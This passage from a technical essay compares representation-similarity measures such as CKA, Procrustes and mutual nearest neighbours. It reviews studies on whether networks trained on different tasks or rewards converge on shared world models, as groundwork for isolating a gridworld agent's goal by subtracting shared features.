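where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, write the same quantity in terms of covariances, which is easier to compute by hand: add up the squared covariances between the two agents' features, then divide by the corresponding totals within each agent. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a representation leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it in one direction does not. For the red and green agents, the covariances between them give 200 and the denominator is 10,001, so CKA is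 0.02.

Kornblith and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should count stretching as a difference, because networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on their high-variance directions. They tested several measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, a good measure should rate the layer at the same depth in another network as the most similar. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best version of CCA. Every measure did reasonably well on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, so the gap there largely closed.

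Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating and reflecting one representation to fit the other as closely as possible:

$$\min_{Q}\lVert X - YQ\rVert_F, \qquad Q^\top Q = I.$$

A closely related score from 0 to 1 is $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_* / (\lVert X\rVert_F \lVert Y\rVert_F)$, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is invariant to the same changes as CKA, but gives less weight to the directions with the most variance. The red and green agents score 0.20.

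Two further measures compare relations between inputs. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, a researcher computes the distance between every pair of inputs in each representation, then computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The result depends only on the order of the distances, so RSA would not detect a case where one agent's representation exaggerated the difference between near and distant keys without changing that order.

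Mutual nearest-neighbour agreement (mKNN), the measure Huh and colleagues used, compares only the $k$ closest inputs to each one:

$$\text{mKNN}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)\rvert,$$

where $N_X(i)$ is the set of input $i$'s nearest neighbours in $X$. A goal feature that moved all the boards with a blue key far away from the rest, while leaving each board's closest neighbours in place, would not affect mKNN at all.

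### How variance drives the score

Suppose two agents share ten uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. Each agent also has one private feature with variance $v$, which is uncorrelated with the shared ones and with the other agent's private feature. The ten shared features each contribute a squared covariance of 1 to the numerator of CKA and the private features contribute nothing, while each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{10+v^2}$. So

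$$\text{CKA} = \frac{10}{10+v^2}.$$

The Procrustes-related score is $10/(10+v)$, and the CCA summary is always $10/11$.

| | $v = 0.1$ | $v = 1$ | $v = 10$ | Red and green agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.02 |
| Procrustes-related score | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.20 |
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 1 |

A feature's effect on behaviour depends on the controller's weights as well as the feature's variance, so CKA can be high even when the agents differ in a feature that largely determines behaviour, and low when they differ in one that has no effect. If the controller multiplies the private feature by 100 and each shared feature by 1, then at $v = 0.1$ the private feature accounts for 99% of the variance in the controller's output. CKA would still be 0.999, even if that feature represented the whole goal. At $v = 10$, the controller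 might give the private feature a weight of zero, so that it doesn't influence behaviour. CKA would then be 0.09, even though half the variance in each agent comes from shared features.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that when one component of a representation changes, CKA depends on the square of that component's variance, while the Procrustes-related score depends on the variance itself. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured the practical effect. They trained ten copies of the language model BERT from different starts and made 14 versions of each copy's representations by deleting more and more of the lowest-variance components. They tested how accurately a probe could read a sentence's sentiment from each version. PWCCA tracked the loss of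 accuracy best, with Procrustes next and CKA far behind. In their other tests, CKA and PWCCA each did well on some and badly on others, while Procrustes was usually near the top.

Procrustes is therefore worth using alongside CKA, though it also gives little weight to low-variance features. Neither measure identifies the feature responsible for a difference.

### The seed baseline

Suppose a blue agent and a purple agent have a CKA of 0.80. If two blue agents trained from different seeds also score 0.80, the comparison shows no effect of the reward. If two blue agents typically score 0.95, the difference in reward may explain the lower score.

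The seed baseline can hide large changes to a representation. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) counts a change to an image classifier's representation as detectable only if it alters the similarity score more than changing the seed does. By this test, CKA did not detect the removal of components until an average of 99% were gone, compared with 90.25% for the measure the paper proposes.

Low-variance features are especially hard to separate from differences between seeds. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on the same ten-class image task mainly shared their high-variance directions. In the second-to-last layer, the shared part had about ten dimensions, matching the number of classes. A low-variance goal feature would sit among many directions that differ between seeds even when the reward is the same.

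More training data may not make two runs' representations agree. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. As with the boats, the encoder can stretch its representation in any direction if the later weights undo the change. Under plain gradient descent, the amount of stretching depends on the initial weights, and at every sample size, all 48 pairs of runs they compared had a CKA below 0.99. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably with about 4,000 or more examples. Their results for image-classifying networks contradicted several of their predictions, but weight decay still removed the extra disagreement about distances. It would be reasonable to train all the blue and purple agents with weight decay, although Shi and colleagues did not test agents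 trained with reinforcement learning.

A valid comparison needs several agents for each reward. Five blue and five purple agents give 20 pairs with the same reward and 25 with different rewards, and the researcher measures the gap in average similarity between these two sets of pairs. The pairs are not independent, because each agent appears in nine of them. A researcher can account for this by reshuffling the labels "blue" and "purple" among the ten agents and recomputing the gap. Ten agents can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With three agents per reward there are only ten splits, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.1 and no result could reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

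The comparison also needs untrained networks as a control. Boards that look alike tend to produce similar activations even in a network with random weights, so two agents can seem to share a model of the world only because their inputs are similar. Kornblith and colleagues compared image classifiers trained on two different datasets, with ten networks of each type. The early layers of the trained networks resembled one another much more than they resembled those of untrained networks. If the blue and purple agents were no more alike than two untrained networks, their similarity would not be evidence that they had learned anything in common.

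The inputs should come from more than one agent's behaviour. A recording of a blue agent contains many approaches to blue keys and few to purple ones, so features about blue keys vary more in it. In the worked example, the private variance $v$ depends on the recording as well as the agent, so the same two agents could score 0.999 on one set of boards and 0.09 on another. Researchers can pool recordings from both groups, add some random play, and check whether the result holds on each part separately.

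Comparing agents with each other doesn't show whether the part they share represents the environment. A researcher can test this by comparing each agent with the environment itself. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) counts the moves $D_{ij}$ needed to get from each state $i$ to every other state $j$, converts the counts into similarities $\gamma^{D_{ij}}$, and computes CKA between the resulting matrix and each layer's representations. If the blue and purple agents both had high CKA with a matrix built this way from the rooms, the layout would probably be part of what they share.

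### What similarity arises by chance

CKA can be well above zero for two representations that have nothing to do with each other. Shi and colleagues give its average value when the inputs are paired at random:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{d_X d_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions over which each representation spreads its variance. With an effective dimension of 100 for both agents, the chance level is 0.1 for 1,001 inputs and 0.5 for 201. For mKNN it is $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, regardless of the networks' size.

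This dependence on size led Gröger and colleagues to re-examine the evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis. They identified two ways larger models can appear more alike. Wider models tend to have more dimensions, which raises the CKA score expected by chance. Width also inflates CKA between representations that really are related. Gröger and colleagues proved that in a simple model with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

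The correction they propose shuffles the rows of $Y$, so that each input in one model is paired with an unrelated input in the other, and recomputes the score. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what the measure produces when there is no relationship. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores together with the real one, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

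for a measure whose maximum is 1. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, the procedure applies the same shuffle to all the layers and takes the maximum again each time, so the threshold also accounts for the search. In tests on independent random data, calibrated scores stayed at zero while raw CKA rose with width and its maximum rose with depth.

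Gröger and colleagues then applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching text. For each measure they calculated how strongly the similarity score correlated with the language model's capability. (The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of pairs.)

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
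| CKA with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance. The evidence that better models are more alike in their overall geometry largely disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 remained. The trend in nearest neighbours barely changed. A version of CKA that depends on exact distances between very close points showed no significant alignment for most pairs, so the models matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues called the narrower claim, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

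The permutation test is easy for blue and purple agents to pass, because it only tests whether two networks are related at all, and two agents that see the same boards almost certainly are. The seed baseline is a more useful comparison, and it also removes much of the problem with size. If all the agents have the same width and depth, chance similarity raises the same-reward and different-reward scores by about the same amount, unless one reward produces representations with a higher effective dimension. Researchers who use the permutation test should shuffle whole episodes, because the test's guarantee assumes that rows are interchangeable, and consecutive moments in an episode resemble each other.

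Even an unbiased estimate of similarity has some error because it uses only a sample of inputs. Insulla and colleagues give a bound on this error for kernel alignment, the general form of CKA. For 1,000 independent inputs, the bound is 0.34 at 95% confidence. The actual error is usually far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the possible error is still a reason to repeat the comparison on new boards before interpreting a gap of 0.02.

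### Which inputs are near, and how near

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the conclusion that convergence is local. It pointed out that mKNN is local and CKA is global, but also that mKNN compares only *which* inputs are related, while CKA depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain the contrast Gröger and colleagues found.

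To separate them, You and colleagues used a global measure that, like mKNN, leaves distances out. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Each model's tree has $n-1$ links for $n$ inputs, and the score is the fraction of these that appear in both models' trees. On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with model capacity after calibration, and it ranked the pairs much as mKNN did, with a correlation of 0.968.

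They then made both measures stricter by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert\log(d_X/d_Y)\rvert}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its normalised lengths in the two models and $\tau$ here sets the tolerance. A 10% mismatch in length keeps 91% of its weight at $\tau = 1$ and 39% at $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the local score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the global one to 34.9%, and at $\tau = 0.01$ they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. The increase with model size also weakened. Local and global agreement behaved alike until the strictest settings, which led You and colleagues to conclude that models converge on relations more than on distances, at both scales. This agrees with what Gröger and colleagues found about nearby distances but disputes their restriction of the convergence to local neighbourhoods.

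Shi and colleagues replied to both papers in October. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models' trees shared. So the supposedly global score also mostly measured nearest neighbours. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

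Shi and colleagues also questioned whether the global trend had disappeared. The layers with the largest effective dimension have the highest chance level for CKA, and these layers can set the threshold for the maximum over all layers. Calibrating that maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they fixed the layer at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the direction of the CKA trend in any of the four families they tested. Two of the families had only three models each, so their trends are weak evidence, but the question of global convergence is open again.

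In theory, different training objectives can lead two networks to agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a small idealised model, two learners with different objectives converge on exactly the same ordering while their CKA stays below 1. A reward is a different kind of objective, but the result shows that low CKA need not mean that two networks have learned different relations. However, this mechanism explained very little of the disagreement between the actual vision and language models. Allowing for any order-preserving distortion, beyond rescaling and shifting, typically accounted for about 0.1% of the disagreement or less.

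Some seemingly minor details affected these results. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept ten neighbours, the median mKNN between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores for pairs of language models that differed only in their seed hardly changed. Scores from recordings of different sizes are therefore comparable only if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the size of the recording. In the BLOOMZ family, leaving out a step that clips extreme activations changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.70 to −1.00, and the correlation for mKNN changed in much the same way. Someone comparing blue and purple agents should choose the layer, the preprocessing and the number of neighbours before computing any scores.

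## Whether networks trained on different tasks in one world converge

Park (2026), *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, is the closest controlled test of whether different objectives lead networks to the same model of a world. Park placed 5,075 real cities on a flat plane by their coordinates and named each with a random number. Small transformers then learned to answer geometric questions about the cities. They never saw the coordinates, only lines of text such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, which gives the distance between two cities.

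Park used seven tasks, and began by training separate networks on each one alone.

| Task | What the network must answer | How its activations arranged the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline of a polygon of cities? | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
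| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of a group of others? | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Do two line segments between cities cross? | None, as the network failed to learn the task |

All six networks that learned their task contained the map. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from their activations with an $R^2$ close to 1, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But the networks did not resemble each other much. CKA between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48, and the distance network was the least similar to the others at every layer Park compared. Networks trained on the same task also varied considerably between seeds.

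So two networks can both contain the whole map and still have quite different activations. The probe uses only two directions, and Park saw much of the difference in the others. If a researcher subtracted the angle network's activations from the distance network's, the remainder would be large even though both networks contain the same information about where the cities are. Shi and colleagues propose describing what two networks share by the whole set of similarity tests the pair passes. This suits the case better than a single score, because these networks pass a test for decodable coordinates but do badly on one for matching geometry.

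### What a second task changes

Park then trained networks on two or three tasks each. Average CKA rose to about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 between networks with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and triangle area and another on compass and perimeter. Training on a third task did not increase similarity further in those layers, but it did in layer 3.

The seed baseline also rose. When Park compared two-task networks at layer 5, similarity was always at least 0.89 between networks trained on the same pair of tasks from different seeds, and always above 0.84 between networks trained on different pairs. Changing the tasks therefore lowered similarity only a little more than changing the seed did, as premise 1 of the subtraction strategy requires.

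Chance can't explain these scores. Park compared roughly 4,500 cities using 256 numbers for each, so by the formula for randomly paired inputs, chance would contribute at most about 0.06. The failed crossing network, an accidental control, received the same city names as the others, but its CKA with them was near zero, so the similarity among the others must come from what they learned.

The comparison still confounds the number of tasks with the number of distinct training lines. Every network trained on 42 million lines in total, but Park generated a million distinct lines per task, so a two-task network saw twice as many distinct lines as a single-task network, each half as often. Training a single-task network on two million distinct lines would show how much of the convergence comes from variety in the data rather than in the tasks. Park argues that the variety of tasks is responsible,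 partly because the single-task networks also reached high accuracy.

The result supports Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis, the idea that each additional task leaves a network fewer suitable representations to choose from. The argument is simplest for networks that share their tasks, and it needs an extra assumption when the tasks differ. One network has to find a representation that suits distance and area, and the other has to find one that suits compass and perimeter. Each has few options, but the two sets need not overlap. The networks will converge only if the representations left in each set are near a common one, such as a plain copy of the map. Park's comparison of disjoint task sets tests this assumption, which seems to hold in this small world.

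It is less clear what the extra tasks rule out. The distances between all pairs of cities already determine the whole map except for its position, orientation and reflection, all of which CKA ignores. The distance task therefore excludes every wrong map by itself, but it produced the most unusual representation. So a second task must rule out some awkward ways of storing the right map. A network trained on all seven tasks stored it so plainly that its activations, plotted along their directions of greatest variance, formed a recognisable map of the world. Park leaves open why this happens.

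### New cities and divergent tasks

Park's next experiment shows a limit to the convergence. Park added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, to the seven-task network's world. Park then fine-tuned the network on one task's questions about Atlantis, mixed with some of the original data, and tested whether it could use the new cities in the other six tasks. After fine-tuning on the angle task, the network could use the new cities fairly well in every task. When it was fine-tuned on the distance task instead, it could use them only for distances.

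The problem was clearer when networks learned about Atlantis from two tasks. Such a network should do at least as well on any third task as one that learned from the better of the two alone. Park tried all 21 pairs, and the pairs that included distance did worse than this. Probes trained on the other cities also misplaced Atlantis, with errors nearly ten times larger when distance was one of the two tasks. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as anywhere else, so the location didn't cause the errors.

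Park calls distance a divergent task, meaning that networks trained only on distance have low CKA with networks trained on other single tasks. The proposed explanation is that training on distance writes new information into parts of the activations that the other tasks don't use. So a network may use a shared map to answer questions but fail to update that map when it learns. The evidence is a correlation that includes only one clearly divergent task, although a network twice as wide showed the same effect.

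Instead of training blue and purple agents from scratch, a researcher could train one agent on general skills, copy it, and fine-tune one copy for each colour. The copies' encoders would start out identical, which would make them easier to match. But each copy would keep learning about the boards, and if one reward behaved like the distance task, the copy trained on it could represent new facts in a way that has no counterpart in the other. Those facts would then appear in the residue, and a researcher might mistake them for a goal.

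### Permutations, where convergence is weaker

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test in two other worlds that found much less agreement. One world consists of integers, with tasks such as addition and finding a greatest common divisor. The other consists of permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$. Each permutation task is to compute a single property, such as the number of descents, which are places where an entry is larger than the one after it. For example, the permutation 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents.

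For the permutations, Meng and colleagues trained 48 transformers on one property each, with 16 properties and three seeds per property. They chose eight pairs of properties in advance because the properties in each pair have a known mathematical relation. Average CKA was 0.1375 for the related pairs and 0.0903 for the other 112 pairs. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 0.015$), but both averages are very low. With 4,096 permutations and 256 numbers for each permutation, chance alone could contribute up to about 0.06 to each average.

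In a follow-up experiment, Meng and colleagues tested what the related networks had in common. One related pair is descents and recoils. The recoils of a permutation are the descents of its inverse, which lists the position of 1, then the position of 2, and so on. When the descents network received a permutation and the recoils network received its inverse, their CKA was higher than when both received the same permutation. For all eight relations, the correct transformation gave a higher CKA than no transformation or a wrong one. So at least part of what these networks had in common was a way of computing an answer. If they had shared only a neutral description of the permutation, their CKA would have been highest when both received the same one.

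The same check would be useful for the blue and purple agents. A researcher could show the purple agent each board with the key colours swapped. If the similarity rises, the agents probably represent the keys as target and non-target more than as blue and purple.

The results were mixed when Meng and colleagues trained each network on four properties. They varied how many related pairs linked the two networks' sets of properties, which never overlapped:

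| Related pairs between the two sets | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CKA | 0.2935 | 0.2752 | 0.2662 | 0.3648 |

Only one of the 12 series of networks behind these averages rose steadily, and the difference between zero and four related pairs was well within the noise, so relatedness had no reliable effect. But networks trained on four unrelated properties scored about three times as high as networks trained on one. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments, but it agrees in direction with Park's result.

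Meng and colleagues also asked how much the networks represented about properties they were not trained on. They fitted linear probes to predict these properties from the final layer, and used networks with random weights as a baseline.

| Properties trained on | None (random weights) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average $R^2$ on untrained properties | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.259 | 0.272 | 0.308 | 0.301 |

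A random network scores above zero because it scrambles its input without destroying all the information in it, and the probe can recover some of that information. Training on one property made the others no easier to decode than they were before training. This is probably the most worrying result in either study for premise 1. By analogy, an agent that only fetches blue keys might represent purple keys no better than an untrained network does. A probe could still find purple keys in its activations, and a careless researcher might take this as evidence that the agent had learned about them.

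### Why the two studies may differ

In Park's world, the input gives each city's name but not its location, so the network has to infer two hidden coordinates for every city, and every task is a function of the same coordinates. A permutation is fully visible in the input, so the network has no hidden values to infer. The number of descents and the length of the longest cycle depend on quite different aspects of the permutation, so a network trained to compute only one of them can ignore the other.

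The amount of training also differed. Park's networks each trained on 42 million lines, about 33 times the 1.28 million examples used for each of Meng and colleagues' networks. Because Meng and colleagues kept the total fixed as they added tasks, a network trained on 16 properties got only about 80,000 examples of each. This clearly hurt performance in the integer world, where accuracy on addition fell from 86% with eight tasks to 35% with sixteen. Some of the networks may have looked different because they hadn't finished learning.

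The studies also differed in which layers they measured. Park mostly used the fifth of six layers, while Meng and colleagues used the last, where activations may be more specialised for the network's output. In the integer world, probes did better on the middle layers than on the last. No one has isolated the effect of any of these differences, so it is too early to say which matters most.

If hidden information is the main reason, the design of the gridworld matters a good deal. An agent that sees the whole board at every step is much like the permutation networks, since it can compute what its own reward requires and ignore the rest. An agent that sees only nearby squares has to remember the layout of the rooms to earn any reward that requires travelling all over the board. Two agents with this limited view seem more likely to end up with a common map.

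Both studies used prediction tasks, not rewards. Every question had a correct answer, and every network learned from a fixed set of examples. Rewarded agents generate their own training data through their actions, which could make them less alike than the map networks. But the blue and purple agents both output a move on the board, which could make them more alike than Park's networks, one of which outputs an angle and another true or false. The studies don't show which effect would be larger.

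### What competence at many goals guarantees

The theorem of Richens and colleagues does concern agents, and it holds however they were trained. It assumes that the agent is competent, sees the full state, always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, and takes its goal as an input. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Strictly, the gridworld satisfies these conditions only if collected keys reappear, because otherwise a board can never return to the state it was in before a key was collected.

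The proof extracts transition probabilities from the agent's bets. Suppose one door in the gridworld sticks, and a push opens it 30% of the time. A researcher gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. Both require pushing the door 20 times and returning after each attempt, but one requires the door to open at most $r$ times and the other requires it to open more than $r$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these.

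At $r = 5$, the chance of "at most" is 42% and the chance of "more than" is 58%, so a perfect agent picks "more than". At $r = 6$, the chances are 61% and 39%, so it switches to "at most". The switch occurs at the median number of successes, and $6/20$ gives the door's probability of 0.3. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise, but more attempts improve the precision.

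The bets also show why the guarantee doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues proved this by constructing an agent of this kind that is optimal whatever the transition probability is.

The procedure can't be used on an agent with one long-term goal, because it requires offering the agent a choice of goals. This applies to the blue agent, even though it may plan many steps ahead. Its policy does reveal, for instance, that it considers one route to a blue key better than another. But Richens and colleagues note that fully determining the environment requires the optimal policy for several goals. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a single-goal agent has a world model, though it doesn't rule one out.

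The competence requirement is less strict in practice than in the proof. Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the proof's guarantee did not apply, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of the theorem's other assumptions, extending it to agents that randomise their choices and agents that can't see the full state. A randomising agent has to achieve more than half the best possible success rate, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would achieve at least half and its choices would reveal nothing.

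Cifuentes also found simpler bets that are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The agent chooses between the door opening on $r$ pushes in a row and staying shut on $s$ pushes in a row. A perfect agent would prefer "opens on the next push" (30%) to "stays shut four times running" (24%), but would prefer "stays shut three times running" (34%) to "opens on the next push". Those two choices alone place the probability of the door opening between 0.28 and 0.32.

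The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true state of the environment, even if the agent can't observe it. The agent isn't penalized for taking a long time, so it can make its opening bet and then wander at random until it has tried the door often enough. It only has to know which option is more likely. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer to observations instead. In a world where everything looks the same, an agent could achieve such goals perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying states.

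### Information in a policy and features in a network

An agent's actions depend on its activations, so the information that Richens and colleagues recover from its behaviour must be in the activations or in the weights that act on them. Their theorem doesn't establish where the information is or what form it takes. One agent might store the door's probability as a single number, while another might spread it over a thousand weights without representing it in any one place. The extraction procedure would return 0.3 for both, but subtraction would find no common feature to remove.

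Some newer theorems apply to the agent's memory, which is closer to what subtraction compares. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that isn't told which version of an environment it is in. Suppose the grey ball tends to roll clockwise on some boards and anticlockwise on others, and all good routes pass through one junction. If the best move there for a given goal depends on the ball's direction, a sufficiently good agent must have different memories at the junction on the two kinds of board. If its memory is also rich enough to predict how well it would do at a suitable range of test goals, someone could decode the local transition probabilities from that memory.

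Yamin and colleagues' result requires an agent to remember a difference only if it affects the best action for one of the agent's goals. For example, the ball's direction might determine the best route to a blue key but not matter to the purple agent, which could then forget it.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives conditions under which two agents' memories really do match. The agents take bets on events, such as whether a certain series of moves will lead to a certain observation. Their memories must carry the same distinctions, and be convertible into one another, if three conditions hold:

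1. Both agents face the same family of bets.
2. Both lose almost nothing compared with perfect betting.
3. Neither memory distinguishes between histories that call for the same confident bets throughout.

Blue and purple agents fail the first condition by design. Suppose two histories differ only in the location of a purple key, and this location doesn't affect any bet about reaching blue keys. A minimal blue agent treats the two histories as the same, while a purple agent has to tell them apart, so neither memory can be converted into the other. The two lakes example has the same problem, but this case doesn't require linear dynamics.

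The third condition is doubtful for trained networks, which often carry information they don't need. Even the untrained, random networks of Meng and colleagues pass along some information about every property. Two agents with the same reward could keep different extra information, which is one possible reason Park's single-task networks varied so much between seeds.

Even when all three conditions hold, Nayebi's theorem guarantees only that some conversion between the two memories exists, and it could be highly non-linear. One memory might store a position as two coordinates and the other as an arbitrary code number for each square. They would carry the same information, but CKA could be low and no linear map would turn the coordinates into the codes. So the theorem can be true in the gridworld even if the agents' activations look very different when compared.

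### Agents with one objective each

Both experiments and theory support convergence most strongly for networks trained on many objectives. The subtraction strategy usually compares agents trained on one objective each, because the difference in reward is then easy to describe. But training on a single objective also removes much of the pressure on the agents to learn the same things about the world.

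A compromise would be to train the agents on mostly the same objectives. On some boards both agents could earn points for reaching a particular door, and on others for visiting every room. On the rest, one would collect blue keys and the other purple keys. Training would then reward both agents for learning the rooms and the ball in detail, while their rewards would still differ only in key color. Park's results suggest that even one additional task could help considerably. Meng and colleagues' results suggest that its effect would depend on the world and on how thoroughly the agents learned each task.

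Agents trained on the extra tasks would need a signal indicating the current task, and a network could learn to look up its objective from that signal at every step. Comparing a blue and a purple agent trained this way might reveal how each interprets the signal for "collect keys". That would be useful, but an agent trained on only one objective receives no such signal and may represent its goal quite differently.

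## Differences that are not goals, and goals that leave no difference

A reward affects both what an agent pursues and which situations it has to tell apart, so two agents with different rewards may sort the same situations into different categories. That difference will be part of the residue.

### Which states a reward lets an agent merge

Bisimulation is a standard definition of when an agent can safely treat two states as one. States $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$ and every class $C$ of bisimilar states,

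$$r(s,a)=r(t,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid t,a).$$

For two states in the same class, each action earns the same immediate reward and has the same probability of leading to any given class. The definition includes the reward $r$, so changing $r$ can change the classes even though the environment stays the same.

Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, use a board of three rows and three columns. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and earns a point for entering the right column. All the squares in a column are bisimilar, so the agent needs only three categories, one for each column. If it earned the point for entering the top row instead, the categories would be the three rows. Suppose one agent has a neuron for each column and another has a neuron for each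 row. Over the nine squares, their CKA is exactly 0. The agents differ because each represents the coordinate it needs for its own reward, horizontal in one and vertical in the other, but neither coordinate is a goal.

An agent can often discard even more information. Lehnert and colleagues distinguish reward-predictive representations, which keep enough information to predict the rewards from any sequence of actions, from reward-maximising ones, which keep only enough to choose the best actions. When the right column gives the reward, the best move is always "right", so a reward-maximising representation can merge all nine squares into one.

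In *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) consider a case where the middle column gives the reward instead. The three reward-predictive categories still work, and the agent only has to learn to step left from the right column. The single reward-maximising category is useless because the agent can't tell which side of the middle it is on.

Suppose a researcher compares an agent trained on the right column with one trained on the middle column, and both have learned reward-maximising representations. The right-column agent's representation is the same on every square, while the middle-column agent's distinguishes left from right. The difference between them is therefore the agent's position, a world-model feature that appears only because one reward was easier to earn than the other.

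Lehnert and colleagues tested how well the two kinds of representation carry over to new tasks. They scored all 21,147 possible groupings of nine states on one task, then tried the best 5% on other tasks with different rewards and transitions. The groupings that best predicted rewards yielded more reward on the new tasks, on average, than those that had yielded the most on the first task. They also built sequences of 20 tasks from just two hidden groupings. An agent that selected groupings by prediction needed only those two to perform optimally, while one that selected them by reward needed at least four or five.

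This suggests a control in which each agent gets an extra output that predicts both agents' rewards. The row agent and the column agent would then both have to distinguish all nine squares, but they could still give those distinctions unequal weight. As with the red and green boats, each agent could use a much larger scale for the coordinate that matters to its own reward. An agent could also keep the other coordinate in features that the extra output uses but its controller doesn't.

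### The learning algorithm has its own effect

Two agents can categorise states differently even when they are trained on the same reward. In the labyrinth experiment of Halvagal and colleagues, one agent learned with DQN, which estimates the total reward each action would bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other learned with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Both agents had to make six left-or-right choices in a row to reach the same goal, and their networks had the same architecture up to the output layers.

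Halvagal and colleagues compared two ways of grouping the labyrinth's states. The first groups states that have the same best action. The second uses the task's symmetries, which they define with an MDP homomorphism, a looser relative of bisimulation that can rename actions as well as merge states. For example, on a board of four squares with the goal at the top right, the top-left and bottom-right squares are mirror images. The agent reaches the goal by going right from the top-left square or up from the bottom-right one. Bisimulation keeps these squares apart because the same action has different results in each, but a homomorphism can merge them by swapping "right" with "up".

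After training, DQN's activations were similar for symmetric states and much less similar for states that only shared a best action. PPO's activations had the opposite pattern. Both agents solved the labyrinth, so this difference was not visible in their behaviour.

The two groupings overlap, which could have confounded the result. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% were symmetric and 30% shared a best action. Among the symmetric pairs, 62% also shared a best action, so DQN would show some similarity between same-action states even if it organised them only by symmetry. But only 5% of same-action pairs were symmetric, so symmetry can't explain PPO's pattern.

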